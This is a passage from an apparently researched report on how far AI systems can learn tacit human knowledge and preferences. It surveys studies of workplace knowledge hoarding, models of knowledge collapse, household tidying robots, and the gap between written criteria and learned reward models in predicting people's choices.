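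Fear of AI can also stop people from teaching one another. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) describes the technology consultancy Adaptavist's survey of 4,000 knowledge workers in four countries. Some 35% said they guarded knowledge to protect their jobs, and 38% were reluctant to train others in their own strengths.

How much this limits AI depends on how many people share the knowledge. If thousands of accountants know a technique, a developer needs only a few who are willing to sell it. The only machine operator who understands an old press has much more power to refuse. People can also hide relational knowledge, such as an undocumented fix, more easily than they can hide how they talk to customers when the company records every call.

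### What happens if people stop learning

Even if everyone cooperated, a model trained on today's workers would need new knowledge later. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) analyses how AI could reduce the supply of that knowledge. To make a good decision, a person needs both general knowledge and knowledge of her own situation. An investor, for example, has to understand bonds and know how much risk she can bear. She usually learns about both through the same effort, and a little of what she learns spreads to other people, though nobody pays her for that. If an AI agent tells her what to buy, she has less reason to make the effort, and other people learn less from her.

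A much simpler set of equations than theirs shows how general knowledge could run out. Let *G* be the amount of general knowledge, *e* the effort people put into learning, and *a* the accuracy of AI advice about their own situations. Suppose a little more effort brings a benefit of *G*/(*a* + *e*)² per unit and costs 1 per unit. General knowledge raises the benefit because it helps people make sense of what they find. Good advice lowers it because they already know most of what they would have found out. People stop when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

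*e* = √*G* − *a*,

or no effort at all if *a* is larger than √*G*. Each year a tenth of general knowledge goes out of date, and people's efforts replace some of it:

next year's *G* = 0.9*G* + 0.1*e*.

Without AI, *G* settles at 1. If *a* is 0.16, *G* settles at 0.64, unless it starts below 0.04, in which case it falls towards zero. If *a* is above 0.25, *G* falls towards zero wherever it starts. This happens even though each person is right to save effort when the advice is good.

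The full model behaves similarly if people readily cut back their effort when advice improves. Society does best with moderately accurate AI advice, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider making advice deliberately less precise. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help. If AI systems can produce new knowledge without people, some general knowledge survives the collapse. The results on choosing experiments give some reason to think AI systems could produce a good deal of new knowledge, at least where they can check their own work.

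There is some evidence that people have begun to contribute less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow now that they can ask an AI system instead, and that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The customer-support agents kept working faster without their AI assistant, which is evidence that AI can also teach people. But they probably learned mostly what their best colleagues already knew.

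The best agents may produce less for the next model to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these agents followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the assistant may be worse at new problems. Cai (2026) models this danger in *The AI Skill Trap*. In the model, AI learns from workers' past actions, and workers rely on AI too much because the harm they do to those data doesn't fall on them. Some workers end up highly skilled, while others depend on AI completely.

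### Effects on employment so far

Mahoney's remark in 2025 that AI had not noticeably affected the job market is harder to defend in 2026. Work can move to AI before anyone loses a job. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, which 7.1% mentioned.

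Young people may be the most affected. According to Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), Stanford economists found in payroll data that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year. Employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners. Whatever the reason, hiring fewer beginners means that fewer people learn tacit knowledge by working beside someone experienced. In a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, firms that automate entry-level work can slow long-term growth by interrupting this learning.

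## The household robot that must judge what its owner wants

A household robot has no experienced colleague to learn from, as a new office worker might, and few people have written down how they like their things tidied. Researchers have therefore tried to find out how much a robot can work out from general knowledge and what it still has to learn in each home.

### A Lego car on the desk

Suppose an owner tells her robot to tidy the desk and then goes out. Behind a bag, the robot finds a sports car made of more than a thousand Lego pieces. A box on the shelf holds loose bricks. A robot with only the rule that Lego belongs in the box might take the car apart, but most people would leave it alone. This example comes from *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, by Kwon, Hu and colleagues.

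To get this right, the robot needs several kinds of knowledge:

| What the robot has to know | Kind of knowledge | Where it could learn this |
|---|---|---|
| People who have built a model usually want to keep it whole | Common-sense preference | Web text, among other sources |
| This car is a finished model, and not bricks that a toddler stuck together | Fact to be seen | A closer look |
| It is on display, and not waiting for someone to put it away | Fact to be seen | Its position, a stand, the dust around it |
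| It belongs to the owner's son | Fact to be seen, with luck | A name on the box, or a question |
| This owner doesn't mind models on her desk | Individual preference | A question, or her past behaviour |

A common-sense preference is a wish that most people in a setting share and would expect a helper to know without being told. The web has plenty of evidence that people want finished toy models left intact, such as photographs of completed sets and complaints about younger brothers who broke them. An individual preference is particular to one person or household. Some families break up their models every weekend to build something else, and a robot could not learn from web text that it was in such a home.

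Web text can supply only the common-sense preferences of the three kinds, but it can help indirectly with the other two. For example, a robot that has learned why people keep models can infer that it should look for a stand, and what to ask the owner if it doesn't find one.

### Looking before deciding

Kwon and colleagues tested this combination of general knowledge and looking. They collected photographs of 308 objects on 70 cluttered surfaces, mostly office desks. For each object, a language model wrote five ways of tidying it, each suited to a different possible state. A cup, for example, might be clean, stained, cracked, full of coffee or full of pens. Five people looked at the photographs and chose the best action, and the majority's choice counted as correct.

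The system started with a list of the objects. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, reasoned about the right way to tidy each object and wrote a question whose answer would affect the choice of action, such as whether the car was made of Lego. It also chose the angle for a close-up photograph, which a separate model that could process images used to answer the question. After up to five rounds, GPT-4 chose one of the five actions.

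The system was 27.7% more accurate on average than a version that had only the list of objects. The close-ups made less difference, as a version that asked questions but used the original wide photograph did about 6% worse, a difference that could have been due to chance.

In a smaller test, a real robot arm had to deal with 11 objects that the researchers had chosen so that the right action would be obvious. When a person answered GPT-4's questions about the photographs, GPT-4 chose correctly for ten objects, as many as a person who made the choices directly. When the image model answered the questions, GPT-4 got only eight right. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that GPT-4 had already learned the shared norms and that the system's main weakness was in getting information from the photographs.

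The larger test was harder even for people. The five people who judged each object agreed only 67% of the time on average, and Kwon and colleagues were puzzled that a person who could see all the photographs did not score higher. Some of the disagreements were about how much dust makes a keyboard dirty, though nearly everyone shares the norm that a keyboard should be clean.

The researchers examined nine questions that this person and the system had got wrong in the same way. A participant attributed eight of them to a missing preference and suggested what each preference might be. The researchers used one of the eight to adjust their instructions, then gave GPT-4 the missing preferences for the other seven. Accuracy improved by 86%, which must mean it got six of the seven right. This is weak evidence that a robot can use individual preferences, because the participant had worked backwards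 from the right answers. For example, the preference for a candle began "Don't trim the wick", which nearly stated the answer.

### Where people keep things

Tidying also requires a robot to know where things go. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) asked 372 people about 268 types of object, from salt shakers to sports equipment. For each object and room, ten people sorted the room's surfaces and furniture into places where the object might be before tidying, places where it would be afterwards, and places where it would hardly ever be. The sorting took more than 1,600 hours.

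People agreed fairly well about where tools, stationery and sports equipment belong. They agreed much less about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which might go in a cupboard, on a counter or in the fridge. One of the paper's illustrations shows a Lego set as a misplaced object for the robot to put away. That is sensible for a set on the floor of a child's room but would be a serious mistake for the Lego car on the desk.

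Kant and colleagues then trained a language model further on some of these answers and used it to direct a simulated robot. The robot put 30% of objects in a correct place when their types had appeared in training, and 23% when they had not. These scores are a poor measure of the model's common sense, because the robot also had to explore an unfamiliar house, notice what was out of place and find a better place for it before time ran out.

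*Housekeep* also treats a place as correct if more than half of the people chose it, so it tests whether a robot knows the majority's taste. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) goes further by combining the answers into a single imaginary user, who keeps each type of object where the most people would keep it, such as pans in the top cabinet. Nobody's home is average in every respect, so success with this user would not show that a robot could adapt to a real one.

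*Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) drew 100 test cases from real homes. People photographed 74 kitchens and marked where they kept certain things, including bottle openers, plastic food containers, painkillers and screwdrivers. Three other people then looked at each photograph, which showed about 19 drawers and cupboards on average, and guessed where the item was.

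The models were right 38%, 36% and 27% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. Common sense helped them a lot, but they still failed about two times out of three. Even someone who has used kitchens all their life cannot tell from a photograph which of three similar drawers holds the bottle opener, so it is unreasonable to expect a model to learn this from text.

The best automatic system scored 23%. It described each drawer and cupboard in words, such as "a narrow cabinet door above the countertop", and asked GPT-4 or the open model LLaMA-3.3 to choose one. With only 100 cases, the difference between 23% and the weakest person's 27% could easily be chance. When Levi Richter and colleagues showed the photographs directly to models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models scored between 1% and 8%. But they had to give the coordinates of a box around the right drawer, and several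 did worse than random guesses, so they may have learned that spoons go in a drawer but been unable to mark it accurately.

*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons people put things where they do: practical use of space, habit, keeping similar things together, and common sense about what is appropriate. Habit is the hardest for an outsider to guess. If a family has always kept its painkillers in the bread bin, a robot can discover this by opening the bread bin or by asking. A wrong guess in a kitchen usually wastes only a few seconds, but a wrong guess about the Lego car could undo a weekend of someone's work.

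### Requests that leave things out

People also expect help they haven't asked for. Yamasaki, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step or Direct*, studied remarks that are not instructions. In one of their Japanese examples, a person stands in the kitchen with a daikon radish and wonders aloud where she put something. A considerate robot would bring the grater. Recipes that tell cooks to grate a daikon are enough to make this a good guess, even if no text describes such a scene.

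The researchers used 400 scenes from an earlier project, each with one helpful action that the scene's inventor had in mind. They asked five people to choose every considerate action from a list of 40, and accepted an action if at least three people chose it. In 45 scenes no action passed. The other 355 had an average of about one and a half acceptable actions.

GPT-4 received a description of what the person said, where they were and what they were holding. Its first choice was acceptable in 72.7% of the 355 scenes, compared with 5.4% for random choices. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 45.4%, the same as a simple method that picked the action whose wording was most similar to the remark. Of the two models, only GPT-4 had common sense that measurably improved on this simple method, by 27.3 percentage points. Both models are now several generations old.

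This is some of the best evidence that a language model can know what people expect of a helper, because the model received the relevant facts in words and needed no camera or hands. It doesn't show that the knowledge came from web text alone, since GPT-4 had also learned from human ratings. Yamasaki and colleagues also note that they did not study individual users. The person with the radish may have been looking for a peeler, and in the 45 scenes without an accepted action, a majority of strangers would not have done what the scene's inventor wanted.

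Even when an owner knows what they want, a vague request can be hard to follow. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) takes simple household tasks from a simulator and replaces object names with phrases such as "it" or "the heated one". For example, someone might talk about baking a potato and then ask the robot to put "the heated one" in the sink. The 2,700 instructions cover nine levels of difficulty, which differ in how many names are missing and how much misleading or incomplete conversation comes before the request.

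The vague phrases reduced success rates by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the planning method. With one common planning method, the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B completed 46.9% of tasks after a normal conversation with clear names, and 22.1% when nearly all the names were gone. It often picked the wrong object, such as a plate instead of the potato.

The model could usually work out what "the heated one" meant when asked directly, but it failed when it had to interpret the phrase and plan the robot's movements at the same time. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the request in plain words before planning, which raised its success rate by 6.5 points on average. They mostly tested small models that could run on a robot's own computer, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But the result is a reason not to treat every mistake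 by a robot as a gap in what its model learned from text.

### Learning one owner's rules

A few examples might show a robot where its owner keeps her socks when common sense can't. In *TidyBot*, an extended version of a 2023 conference paper, Wu, Antonova and colleagues gave a language model a few such examples. In one case, a yellow shirt and white socks belonged in the drawer, and a purple shirt and a black one belonged in the closet. The model summarised these examples as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then used the rule to place a beige shirt and navy socks.

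The main test had 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things and two examples of what belonged in each place. The model, a version of GPT-3, had to decide where to put objects that were not among the examples.

| What the model had to go on | Correct placements of new objects |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The owner's examples | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own summary of them | 91.2% |
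| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

There were 3.5 possible places per scenario on average, so random choices would have been right about 30% of the time. Common sense did only moderately better. Wu and colleagues note that its choices were sensible but did not match the owner's preferences. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many ways of sorting things, such as by material or season. Common sense would probably do better in real homes, where more people follow the usual customs.

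The improvement from 45.6% to 91.2% shows how text can help even with individual preferences. The owner's examples didn't mention beige shirts, so to apply them to one, the model had to know that beige is a light colour and that people sometimes sort clothes by colour. It could have learned both from text. The examples only had to show which of many familiar rules the owner followed.

A rule like this is easy to say, and the owners in *TidyBot* gave their examples in words. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) looked at preferences that owners show but do not state. In their example, a person guides a robot across a room to throw away a can. She takes the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but makes a detour around an electric drill. Her instruction is the same both times and mentions neither object.

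A robot that only imitated her might learn to avoid drills and then walk over a laptop. Peng and colleagues instead compared pairs of demonstrations. If the paths differed and the instruction could not explain why, their program gave GPT-4 descriptions of both scenes and prompted it for hidden preferences that might explain the difference. GPT-4 listed possible explanations with a probability for each, and the program chose the most likely, in this case that the owner wanted the robot to avoid electronics. In a trial, the four-legged robot Spot then went round a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, although neither had been in its training examples.

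Sometimes the list has no clear favourite. The program measures this by the entropy of the probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

which is low when one explanation stands out and high when several are about equally likely. Suppose there are three explanations with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, *H* is about 0.6. Four equally likely explanations give about 1.4. Peng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0, and above that the robot asks the owner what she prefers.

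In simulations of nine tasks, robots that used this method tended to do better than robots that used only the instruction, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the tasks. A computer program gave the demonstrations, following preferences that most people share, such as keeping food away from a hot stove. GPT-4 was appropriately less certain about personal preferences, such as someone's favourite food. In a study with 12 people, robots that asked about such preferences did better than robots that guessed.

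The method works only if the model can think of the true explanation and put it into words. An owner might avoid the drill because it belonged to her late father. GPT-4 would be unlikely to suggest this, and the robot would wrongly conclude that she also wanted it to avoid the toaster. She might also not know why she took the detour, and then asking her would not help much.

### When to ask

A robot that asks its owner about every object on the desk saves her little work, but one that never asks will eventually make a mistake such as taking the car apart. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for a robot to decide whether to ask or act. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

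The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, that the right step is not on the list. The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities can't be taken at face value, because language models are sometimes confident and wrong. The researchers therefore tried the model on *N* example situations for which they knew the right step, and computed a score for each,

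*κ* = 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right step. A high score means that the right step surprised the model.

Suppose the owner wants the robot to succeed in at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of situations. The researchers sort the scores and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, as *q̂*. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − *q̂*. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

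With 400 examples and a target of 85%, *q̂* is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. When the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. When it gives 0.9 to the plastic bowl, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that if new situations are like the examples and the owner answers correctly, the robot will succeed at least as often as she wanted, on average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, which covers the particular examples they collected. In their experiments, the robot needed 10% to 24% less help than with other methods.

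The guarantee holds however little the model knows. A model with no common sense would give similar probabilities to all the options, and the robot would ask questions all the time. A model with more common sense lets the robot ask fewer questions, so the number of questions is a useful measure of how much a model knows about what people want.

However, the guarantee covers the average over all situations, and an owner cares about her own home. Suppose nine families in ten keep their models and the tenth always takes them apart. A robot that left every model alone without asking would reach a 90% target and be wrong every time in the tenth home. The method also counts all failures equally. Leaving a model on the desk is a minor nuisance, but taking one apart may be impossible to undo, so a sensible owner would want the robot to be much surer before doing that.

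Doing nothing is sometimes better than guessing or asking. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a tidying system that can leave an object unplaced. The paper also identifies a weakness in earlier systems that learn from the state of a room. They typically assume that everything else is already in the right place, so if a guest has left a coat on the piano, such a system might treat the piano as the place where this household keeps its coats.

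### Judgement and movement

Lifting a Lego car without breaking off a wheel requires somatic, or bodily, knowledge. A robot can lack this knowledge and still know exactly what its owner wants, so dropping or breaking the car does not show poor judgement.

Wu and colleagues reported their results in a way that makes the difference clear. Their robot made three attempts at each of eight real scenarios with ten objects, or 240 objects in all, and put 85% of them in the right place. Its overhead cameras located 92.5% of the objects. Of those, it identified the type correctly for 95.5% and carried out the chosen movement successfully for 96.2%. The language model chose the right place and the right movement every time, given the type of object. Multiplying the other three figures gives

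0.925 × 0.955 × 0.962 ≈ 0.85,

so errors in seeing and moving explain all of the failures. A headline score of 85% might have suggested that the robot misunderstood its owner about one time in seven. In fact it never did, although the owner's examples had told it most of what it needed, and the researchers had programmed in where the drawers and boxes were.

Much of the testing in 2026 concerns seeing and moving. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) measures how accurately leading models locate points in an image, estimate depth and judge displacements. OpenAI's Astra had an average displacement error of about 0.6 centimetres, compared with 1.3 for Google's Gemini 4. This accuracy helps a robot pick up a mug, but it doesn't help the robot judge whether its owner has finished her coffee.

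*EmbodiedLab* (2026) is closer to the Lego problem because the models must use a robot to gather information. They work at a laboratory bench with three cameras, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 35.7% of the tasks. If leading models have this much difficulty, a household robot may often fail to find out what is behind the bag, for example, even if it has the common sense to check.

Some new tests do include preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) examines how robots adapt what they do and how they do it to particular users. It covers only preferences that people can put into words and a computer can check automatically. This makes the results easier to compare, but it excludes preferences that owners can't explain, such as when they can recognize a tidy desk but can't say what makes it tidy.

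### A test that could settle the question

None of these experiments was designed to test whether text alone can teach a model what people want from a household helper. Such a test would have to rule out other explanations for success and failure.

The model would have to learn from text alone, without images, human ratings of its answers or recordings from homes. It could have a little extra training in how to answer questions, as long as none of it concerned households. The test should not use robots or cameras. Someone would visit a few hundred real homes and describe what was there in neutral words, because a word like "treasured" would give the answer away. For example, the description might say that a car made of about a thousand Lego pieces stood on the desk beside its empty box.

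The owners would say what they wanted a helper to do with each object. The model and strangers from the same country would then read the same descriptions and guess the owners' answers. The strangers matter because they have lived in homes and know whatever people learn there without reading it. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) already tests 54 models on the unstated preferences of 42 real people, so a comparison with real owners is practical.

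The researchers would also need to search the model's training text for each norm. If hundreds of pages advise visitors not to touch finished Lego models, a correct answer shows only that the model can repeat advice. The more interesting norms are those that nearly all the owners share but no page states.

If the model did as well as the strangers on those cases, that would be strong evidence that text contains enough traces of this judgement for a model to learn it. If it did clearly worse, the researchers could give it a few dozen examples from other homes. A large improvement from so few would suggest that the model already had the knowledge but was not using it, as with the vague requests in *REI-Bench*. If it needed many thousands of examples to catch up, the people who want to collect knowledge by recording and rating would have the stronger argument.

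The test would have to be much larger than most earlier ones. With 100 objects, chance alone can easily move a score of 70% by nine points in either direction. With 2,000 separate objects, the margin is about two points.

When owners want different things, the strangers would often be wrong too, so a low score for the model would not show that web text lacks what people know. In those cases, the researchers could let both the strangers and the model ask the owner questions, and count how many each needed to learn what to do with the car.

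## Judgements people share but cannot explain

Editors, juries and readers often make judgements they can't explain, and written rules do not always help them agree. The legal scholar Daniel Ho found that food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work, rather than writing more rules, reduced the disagreement.

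Ho also worked on a much broader study of how much of a shared judgement people can put into words. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They relied entirely on 317 million judgements that people had already made, such as a conference accepting a paper, a jury awarding a prize or a reader upvoting a joke. Only about 16 million of these appear individually in the data. The rest appear as totals of votes, likes and similar acts.

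The CreativePreferences collection contains 42 tasks in which a program must predict what people chose. The main comparisons use the 28 tasks for which the researchers had results from every predictor they needed.

### Three predictors of the same choice

One of the tasks uses a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. The aim is to predict which stories readers will upvote, and Spangher and colleagues built three predictors for it:

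- **Programs** compute features of the text, such as how the writer has divided it into paragraphs.
- **Written criteria** add things a program can't easily check. A language model reads the story and scores it on statements such as "no stumbles read aloud". A second model learns from past votes how much weight to give each score.
- **The full model** is a language model with eight billion weights, trained directly on the stories and the votes. It can use the criteria scores as well.

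To score a predictor, the researchers take one popular and one unpopular story at random and ask how often it ranks the popular one higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. If *P*, *C* and *F* are the scores of the programs, the criteria and the full model, then

verifiability gap = *C* − *P*,

articulability gap = *F* − *C*.

The articulability gap is the part of people's shared preferences that a trained model predicts but written criteria do not. Preferences are harder to predict on some tasks than on others, so the researchers also divide the gap by *F* − 0.5, the full model's improvement over guessing.

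| Predictor of story upvotes | Score | Improvement on guessing | Share of the full model's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 0.109 | 37% |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.665 | 0.165 | 57% |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.292 | 100% |

The articulability gap here is 0.127, which is 43% of what the full model could predict. Readers may agree on much more than this model learned, so 43% is not a share of everything they agree on.

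### Looking for the missing criteria

A shortage of criteria could explain the gap, so the researchers drew on more than 53,000 that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They also repeatedly showed a language model texts that the current criteria had misjudged, and asked it for new criteria. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and the score was levelling off at about 0.668.

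To estimate the value of criteria they had not found, they adapted capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If nearly every animal in a biologist's latest catch belongs to a species she already knows, she has probably missed few common ones. Let *μ* be the share of criteria proposed in the last round that were new, and *G* the improvement that the whole search had produced. The undiscovered criteria should then add at most

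*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*).

For stories, *G* was 0.015 and *μ* was 0.367, which gives about 0.009. That would raise the criteria only to 0.674.

The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria early. To test it, Spangher and colleagues chose 30 stopping points in their searches and checked whether the rounds after each one gained more than the formula allowed. They report in the main text that the limit held every time, but in their appendix it held at only 18 of the 30 points, and most of the failures were early in a search.

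A harder test added criteria from three other published methods. These raised the score for stories to 0.703, an improvement about four times as large as the formula allowed, and improvements on most of the other tasks also exceeded the formula's limit. With these criteria and the formula's allowance both included, the average gap over 13 tasks fell from 38% to 21%. So nearly half of the original gap came from criteria that the researchers' own search had missed, and a better search might reduce the gap further.

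### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The full model might also score well for the wrong reasons, for example by using a moderator's notice at the end of a post. To find such cues, the researchers shuffled the words of each text, because a feature that still predicts votes afterwards can't be measuring something that depends on word order, such as pacing. They also compared texts of similar length or age, and had a language model judge whether each suspicious feature concerned the quality of the work or only how someone had posted it. To test these checks, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the checks caught it.

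They deleted some of these cues from the texts and corrected for others statistically. For stories, correcting for 70 of them lowered the full model's score from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria. But in ten of 13 tasks, the correction lowered the full model to the level of the criteria or below. This is a harsh test because it also removes real quality that goes with a cue, as when a longer story is also a better one. Still, it leaves stronger evidence of the gap for stories and academic citations than for most other tasks.

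Timing is a problem even for stories, because the time of posting and a story's place in the thread predicted upvotes with a score of 0.829, higher than the full model's score from the text. When Spangher and colleagues took timing into account, the gap shrank from 0.097 to 0.037. A different check, which compared stories with similar places in the thread, left about 70% of the gap.

### Fiction, mathematics and jokes

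In peer review and fiction, the written criteria missed an average of about 39% of what the full model could predict. The average was between 11% and 15% for each of humour, software, mathematics, press releases and public comments on regulations. The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs captured only about 30% of what the full model could predict for humour, but criteria such as whether a joke misdirects its audience raised this to about 85%.

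The figures for mathematics and software look inconsistent at first. Spangher and colleagues say that people can articulate at least 85% of the preference in these fields, but they also report gaps of up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in software. The 85% refers to the average for a field, while the gaps are for single tasks:

| Field | Task | Articulability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Which changes a project accepts | 28% |
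| | Which answer the asker accepts | 12% |
| | Which answers get votes | 8% |
| | Which answers win a bounty | 8% |
| | **Average** | **14%** |
| Mathematics | Which answers get votes | 26% |
| | Which answers win a bounty | 10% |
| | Which answer the asker accepts | 8% |
| | Which competition solutions match the official approach | 5% |
| | **Average** | **12%** |

Even in mathematics, people want more from an answer than correctness. Programs that checked the mathematics could hardly predict which answer an asker would accept. Complete derivations scored higher on the criteria, but voters sometimes preferred a hint. Among upvoted answers that the full model rated much more accurately than the criteria did, 60% gave a hint and left the rest to the asker, compared with 20% of similar answers that both predictors rated well.

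The gap tends to be larger when more people take part in a judgement (rank correlation 0.46 across the 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues say this fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society. However, the correlation mostly reflects differences between kinds of judgement. Criteria do best on selections by a few experts and worst on votes by many people. Experts often have to defend their choices, so they may favour reasons they can state. The pattern is also weak within academic research, where criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about which papers a conference would highlight, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations.

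### What else could produce the gap

Spangher and colleagues tested explanations for the gap other than tacit knowledge and found that these did not account for all of it. This is weaker evidence than showing directly that people cannot state what they know, and they do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. For example, no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might have written better ones.

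The criteria may also have been too general, because the researchers scored every text in a task against the same list. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models in medicine and science with written criteria and found that a fixed list worked worse than criteria written for each question, because the fixed list missed what individual questions required. A list written for one story prompt might likewise include some of what a list for the whole forum misses.

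Spangher and colleagues also tested whether words could convey any of the information that the criteria had missed. They had a language model describe each story in 60 words without showing it how people had voted. A model trained on the descriptions alone scored 0.771, and one trained the same way on the full stories scored 0.802, so the descriptions captured 77% of what the criteria had missed. In a smaller test, removing all praise and criticism from the descriptions made little difference.

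Most of the features that mattered in a story, such as a comic twist at the end, were therefore easy to describe. But nobody had stated how such features combine to make readers prefer one story to another. Similarly, a prize juror may be able to describe two novels accurately but not explain why one is better.

Some judgements also depend on knowing what else people have written. A language model that scores one joke at a time can't detect whether the joke is already well known, and when the researchers asked one to identify overused jokes, it labelled 99% of the jokes overused. For academic papers, they gave the criteria predictor information about how often people had cited similar papers. This closed 46% of the gap for citations, though the same method did not help with jokes. A good part of the citation gap therefore seems to come from familiarity with the field.

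### Learning taste from recorded choices

To test how well a model could predict people's choices from reading alone, the researchers asked the language model that scored the criteria to predict them directly. It had 31 billion weights but had not been trained on the votes, and it scored only 0.607 on stories. The full model, with about a quarter as many weights, scored 0.792 because it had learned from the choices of that forum's readers. Training on more choices also helped. In one series of tests, a model scored 0.714 after training on 6,000 stories, 0.787 after 24,000 and 0.802 after about 77,000.

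On jokes, reading alone brought the untrained model much closer to the full model, with scores of 0.724 and 0.747. The untrained model also did well on citations, scoring 0.835 against 0.884, but it may have remembered which papers became famous. So models can learn some taste that nobody has explained, but in the clearest case they learned it from recorded choices rather than from reading about taste. Reading still helped, since the full model had learned English and the conventions of stories before it saw any votes.

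Many of these choices are recorded on the public web as vote counts rather than sentences, so a developer has to pair each story with its votes before a model can learn from them. This is much cheaper than interviewing readers, but it works only where people leave such records, and few households record how often someone approved of the way the desk looked.

Learned taste can also go out of date. When Spangher and colleagues trained a model on jokes up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020, its advantage over the criteria fell from 0.060 to 0.007. Models trained on older peer-review decisions kept most of their advantage.

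### Written criteria against reward models

Developers can train a language model with a reward model, much like the full model here, or with scores based on written criteria, and their choice affects which texts they reward. Spangher and colleagues had each predictor choose a human-written story for each of 523 prompts. The full model chose a popular story 73% of the time and the predictor based on written criteria did so 67% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice.

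The researchers then tried stories written by AI, a total of 18 per prompt from three language models, along with some by people. The full model's top-ranked story was above about 70% of the others when ranked by the criteria, but the criteria's top-ranked story was above only about 60% when ranked by the full model. For a prompt about a necromancer, a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue ranked higher on the criteria, while a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice ranked higher with the full model.

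Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting for written criteria loses some of people's unwritten preferences. They compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The experiment is only weak evidence for their conclusion. The full model could also use the criteria, so one would expect it to choose stories that satisfied them. The researchers did not ask readers which of the AI stories they preferred, or train a model to write for either predictor.

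Learned reward models do not do consistently better in other comparisons. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 models on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, matched for length and free of errors, using people's recorded preferences as the answers. Standard reward models, which produce only a score, did little better than chance. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing picked the preferred text 81.8% of the time, although their accuracy varied greatly between genres. Writing out the reasons evidently helped. These results are compatible with the full model's success on Reddit stories, because that model had learned from the choices of readers on the same forum, and a reward model trained on one group's choices may be poor at predicting what another group likes.

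*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also found an advantage for written criteria. Its system, which scores answers against criteria written for the task, agreed with human preferences 69.1% of the time on average over several benchmarks. Two much larger reward models that reason in words averaged 65.8% and 65.6%. But the larger models were better on three of the benchmarks. On a set of ordinary chats, one of them scored 95.3%, compared with 85.4% for the criteria-based system. Most developers want a model to handle both ordinary chats and the tasks where written criteria work better, so they have reason to combine criteria for what people can specify with recorded choices for what they can't.

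## How well models predict what people choose

The model that learned the preferences of a Reddit forum's readers could learn from thousands of their votes. A company that wants to know whether people will buy a new toothpaste has no such record, because nobody has tried it yet. Some companies and researchers therefore ask a language model how people would respond. How well this works depends on whether they want a population's average answer, the spread of answers, or one person's answer.

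### Why a correct average can mislead

In this invented example, five people rate how likely they are to buy the toothpaste on a scale from 1 to 5, and two models predict their ratings. The standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
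| Model B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |

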